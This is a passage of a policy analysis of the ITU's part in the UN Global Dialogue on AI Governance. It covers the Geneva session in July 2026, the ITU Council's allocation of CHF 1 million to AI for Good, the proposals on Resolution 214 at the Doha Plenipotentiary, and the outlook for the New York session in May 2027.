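In ITU's *July in Geneva brings critical global AI conversations*, López welcomed the chance to take part in all three events in one week, which probably mattered most for small delegations and groups with little money for travel. On the second day of the Dialogue, a panellist recommended the WSIS Forum as a source of 20 years' experience in bringing governments, companies and civil society together. The other events drew a large crowd, with over 12,000 participants from 177 countries for the week, according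 to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The summit plausibly raised attendance at the Dialogue, but nobody has shown how many people came because of it.

The pairing also made it harder to tell a UN meeting from an ITU event. CSIS had written in 2025 that the yearly Dialogue would start "at" the AI for Good summit, although the resolution placed it only in the summit's margins. The EU's diplomatic service reported on the Dialogue under a title about AI for Good. ITU added to the confusion by presenting all three events as one "Geneva Digital Week". In its closing press release, it described the Dialogue under the heading "From dialogue to delivery", followed by the achievements of its own summit. The similar name of ITU's own AI Governance Dialogue made mistakes more likely.

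ITU also started its own high-level body that week, the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. It has about 44 members, including heads of state, UN agency heads and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it, with Bogdan-Martin as vice-chair. The Commission has no role under the resolution. Its meeting gave ITU direct access to leaders of AI companies but also competed with the Dialogue for attention.

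During the human rights discussion, Linda Bonyo, who heads the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi, complained that AI governance is discussed disproportionately in Geneva. Civil-society groups had wanted the Dialogue held outside New York, but her point shows that moving it to Geneva solved only part of the problem.

### Criticism and the organisers' replies

Global Partners Digital argues that the summary carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it. The organisers reply that they deliberately avoided the constraints of a formal negotiation so that every country could take part on an equal footing. López added that the summary and the Panel's report would provide a basis for the "common understandings" that governments are to discuss in 2027. Governments can ignore a summary they never approved, but a negotiated text might have been vague or might have failed, given US opposition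 to global AI governance. At a closed discussion later in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, some participants called the Geneva talks abstract, while others saw them as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance.

The Co-Chairs also took some time to publish the summary. Five civil-society coalitions were still listing points for it to include on 31 July, more than three weeks after the session, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). When it appeared, CADE ran the headline *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The organisers have not answered this criticism in the UN's FAQ. On the opening day, Tammsaar had said only that the summary would come "later on". The amount of material may explain some of the delay, and the harm was probably small because the next session was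 ten months away. Still, if the Co-Chairs had announced a publication date, participants would have known how long they had to comment.

The criticism that concerns ITU most directly is about access. The five coalitions praised the Co-Chairs' openness but found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that civil society had few chances to engage governments directly. They asked the secretariat to help participants from the global South get visas, to confirm speakers explicitly and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. Participants at a separate meeting on 8 July wanted more transparency about how the organisers shape the agenda and use the inputs they receive.

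Tammsaar called inclusivity the "essence" of the Dialogue, and the organisers point to the open portal, the published submissions, the regional and online consultations, the travel support and the non-governmental co-chair in every cluster. These measures address the charge that outsiders had no way in, but not the complaint about direct exchange with governments, because an organisation can submit a paper and attend both days without a minister ever responding to it. The secretariat, which ITU and UNESCO coordinated, was responsible for addressing the problems with visas, speaker lists and late changes.

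## Who pays for and controls ITU's work, and what follows Geneva

The General Assembly asked for help with the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", but ITU's member states, not the Assembly, control ITU's resources and mandate through the Council and the Plenipotentiary Conference. Nearly every country belongs to both organisations, but many governments send diplomats to the Assembly and communications ministries and regulators to ITU, so a government's support in the Assembly does not guarantee that it will back funding at ITU.

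### ITU's mandate on AI

The main text is ITU's Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). Member states adopted it in Bucharest three years before the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, so it could not give ITU a task in either. Its opening clauses refer to the UN's development goals and the digital divide.

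The United States was one of its sponsors. Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) was a draft of such a resolution, which member states merged with a European draft. Two years later, Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) proposed a companion resolution on AI standards for ITU's standardization assembly in New Delhi. The assembly adopted Resolution 101 on AI, which ITU now cites as its instruction to continue AI for Good.

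ITU has built a large programme on these texts. According to ITU, a review ordered by Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin in 2025 found more than 100 AI activities, from standards for AI in mobile networks to an advice service for small farmers in Lesotho. ITU includes its work for the Panel and the Dialogue in the same portfolio and bases the whole portfolio on "multiple ITU and United Nations (UN) resolutions", so it treats the Assembly's request as a further source of authority. No ITU rule obviously prevents this, but ITU's members could still narrow the mandate or decline to fund it.

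### The request for one million francs

ITU planned to spend 164.3 million Swiss francs (CHF) in 2025. It must save CHF 6 million in 2026 and 2027, and by the spring of 2026 it had found half of that by cutting contractors and staff travel, according to the *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026). But ITU ended 2025 with a surplus of CHF 11.44 million because it spent less and earned more than it expected. Bogdan-Martin asked the Council to let ITU spend most of this on one-off priorities.

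On 30 March, ITU's secretariat told the Council that resources had to "keep pace" with its growing AI work, such as AI for Good, AI standards and the Dialogue. On funding, it referred the Council to its paper on the surplus.

In the April version of that paper, ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026), the secretariat requested CHF 1 million for "AI initiatives", to strengthen AI for Good and carry out "other AI-related mandates". It did not name the Dialogue this time, but the second phrase was broad enough to include it.

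Several members of the Council supported the request, which they thought would help ITU strengthen its position as a leader on AI within the UN system. Others had questions. One asked exactly how ITU would spend the money and what it already spent on AI, given that outside voluntary funding was supposed to cover such initiatives. Another pointed out that ITU had also put savings from 2024 into AI, and asked whether this would continue.

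ITU officials answered by talking about AI for Good. The deputy head of the standardization bureau said the money would pay for short-term staff, and that about 20 new members had joined ITU through AI for Good. Deputy Secretary-General Lamanauskas described the CHF 1 million as working capital to bridge gaps in the summit's yearly sponsorship. Neither is on record as mentioning the Dialogue. Some members still wanted more detail, particularly on AI, and said they could not decide without changes to the paper. A smaller group then met twice and agreed on a new version.

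| Use of the 2025 savings, in CHF million | April proposal | May revision |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed staff departures | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Keeping headquarters running during construction | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Corporate IT systems | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Software for satellite filings | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Regional development initiatives | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Young Professionals Programme | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AI | 1.0 for "AI initiatives" | 1.0 for AI for Good |
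| Backlog in satellite filings | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reserve | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Development fund for digital technologies | 0.56 | Handled separately |

ITU's revised *Allocations of savings* paper, dated 7 May, kept the sum for AI the same but made its purpose much narrower. The money would pay for "18 consultants (SSA) and short-term project staff" for AI for Good in 2026 and 2027. They would handle communications, find sponsors, recruit members, work with other standards bodies, and run training and competitions, with developing countries in mind. The secretariat removed both the phrase about other mandates and a reference to an "AI Fund" that ITU had set up in 2025.

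The committee recommended the revised text, and the Council adopted the allocations as Resolution 1439, which ITU (2026) lists under 21 May. Its summary of the session describes the AI item as "short-term staffing for AI for Good and other initiatives". This wording is slightly looser than the May draft's, and like the draft, it does not mention the Dialogue. Any money left at the end of 2029 goes to ITU's reserve.

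Nobody criticised ITU's work on the Dialogue in the recorded debate on the savings, so the change is not evidence that members opposed it. A simpler explanation is that members wanted to know what the money would fund, and the secretariat named the programme backed by the clearest instruction, Resolution 101. By then the Geneva session was only two months away, while the money was meant to last two years.

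The sum is also small. If the figure of 18 covers everyone, the money comes to about CHF 56,000 per person over the two years, which suggests short or part-time contracts. Some of these people may have helped the Dialogue indirectly, since the two events were held at the same venue in the same week, but the Council did not pay them to do so.

It is unclear what the Dialogue cost ITU. The secretariat's March report gave neither a budget for the Geneva session nor the number of staff working on it. ITU probably relied on existing staff, as the Assembly had intended. Foundations and one foreign ministry helped pay for participants' travel, but not for the secretariat's own work. Without these figures, ITU's members cannot easily judge whether coordinating a UN meeting took staff away from other tasks.

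### Sponsors or member states

The argument over CHF 1 million was part of a larger one about how ITU should fund its AI work, which came up again when the Council's committee discussed the draft financial plan for 2028 to 2031. Several members thought a dedicated AI fund was premature and wanted AI work, including AI for Good, to remain voluntarily funded. Others replied that voluntary funding did not match ITU's ambitions and could be unreliable and unfair, especially for developing countries. One warned that donors often earmark their contributions, which leaves ITU less free to set its own priorities.

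Those who wanted to keep AI out of the regular budget could point to ITU's older duties. A government files a satellite operator's plans with ITU before the operator can use radio frequencies with international recognition. ITU should process these filings within about four months but was taking about 14. In December 2025 alone it received filings for about 200,000 satellites, and a competing operator then announced plans to file for a million. Members doubled the money for clearing this backlog between April and May. They took the extra half-million from the planned transfer to the reserve and did not cut the AI item.

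However, relying on voluntary funding means that AI for Good needs sponsors, and technology companies are natural candidates. At the Dialogue, governments discuss how to govern those companies' products. The two events have separate programmes, and nothing suggests that a sponsor influenced the Dialogue. But if ITU helps to coordinate the Dialogue while its main AI programme depends on sponsorship, outsiders have a reason to want to know who the sponsors are and how much they contribute.

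The Council took a step in this direction with the May draft, which instructed Bogdan-Martin to report to the Plenipotentiary Conference on the finances of AI for Good and related projects, including all voluntary and in-kind contributions, and to recommend how to sustain the platform. The instruction did not cover ITU's work for the Panel or the Dialogue.

### What member states wanted from Doha

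The Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. It adopts ITU's strategic and financial plans, elects its leaders and revises its resolutions. Only member states make decisions, while companies, civil society and technical organisations attend as observers.

A week before the conference, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski reported six proposals on Resolution 214 in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*. Five, which he called modest, came from the African regional group, the European regional group, the Arab states, Australia, and, jointly, China, India and Viet Nam. The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

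This was a sharp change in position for a country that had helped write the resolution four years earlier. It fits Washington's other positions since 2025, including its vote against the Panel's membership. Because "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, the change of term might also have left ITU's ordinary work on AI in telephone networks without a clear basis.

The prohibition would have affected the Dialogue more directly. ITU probably could not have coordinated a global dialogue on AI governance while its members forbade it to support AI governance. The United States would have removed one of the organisers but not stopped the Dialogue, because the General Assembly controls it and UNESCO and ODET could have taken over ITU's share of the work.

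Before the conference, the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, made a more moderate case for a narrow ITU role. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) supported ITU studies on AI as long as they stayed within ITU's technical remit and did not duplicate work in other standards bodies and UN processes. The paper listed the Panel and the Dialogue among the developments that could shape proposals in Doha. This position is compatible with ITU's secretariat work, which serves a UN process without competing with it, but it fits less well with ITU's own AI Governance Dialogue.

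The Internet Society's caution comes from a much older dispute. Since 1998, ITU has expanded from telecommunications into digital technologies in general, and some countries want it to have more say over the internet, which the United States and its allies have long resisted. States that want a bigger role for ITU in AI have been less explicit. In the Council they argued mainly about money and leadership within the UN system, and none of the other five proposals for Doha seems to have called for ITU to regulate AI.

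### What the conference decided

CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of ITU's 194 member states attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, the official record of its decisions. Under the agreed priority on AI, ITU is to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international standards and good practice, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI, according to Gibson (2026), *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*.

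This priority does not mention governance, the Panel or the Dialogue. That could mean that the United States got part of what it wanted, or equally that ITU chose the least controversial points for its announcement, since standards and skills have broad support. The adopted text is in the provisional Final Acts, which ITU has restricted to authorised users, so the public cannot yet check whether Resolution 214 now mentions either body or includes any of the American wording.

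ITU could still contribute plenty to the Dialogue through its work on standards and skills, without claiming a role in governance. If a ban on supporting governance work did pass, even that contribution would be harder to justify.

At the conference, member states also re-elected Bogdan-Martin for a second four-year term, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. She had presented ITU's work for the Dialogue as one of its contributions to the UN, so the vote at least shows that this had not lost her much support.

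### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue is due to take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. ITU will not have its own summit nearby. It is also unclear whether ITU will have the same role, because ITU and UNESCO have been named as coordinators only for the Geneva session.

One reason to keep the two agencies is that they have already prepared one session. But ODET already coordinates the Panel's secretariat and is based in New York, as are the diplomats who will do most of the negotiating. ITU's role may well shrink, even if it stays in the joint secretariat.

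New Co-Chairs will lead the consultations on "common understandings" in New York, where governments will discuss what they are prepared to agree on. This differs from Geneva, where the Co-Chairs could write down what they had heard. Governments are more likely to agree on capacity-building than on oversight of the companies that build the most advanced models.

Guterres raised expectations further on 23 November, during the Doha conference, when he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The New York meeting is the only Dialogue scheduled before that deadline. It could help governments find common ground, but they would need to negotiate such a framework elsewhere. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, which leaves the follow-up to his successor.

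His deadline also falls in the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027 and includes the review of the Compact. If the Assembly decided then to close the Panel, it could cut short the members' terms, which run until February 2029.

If the Dialogue continues and keeps alternating between the two cities, it will return to Geneva in 2028. ITU would again be an obvious partner, whether or not its summit is held alongside the Dialogue. By then ITU will be working under its financial plan for 2028 to 2031. In the draft of that plan, its secretariat expected "a moderate reduction in overall staffing levels", and Council members warned against adding to the tasks ITU already has to carry out without funding.
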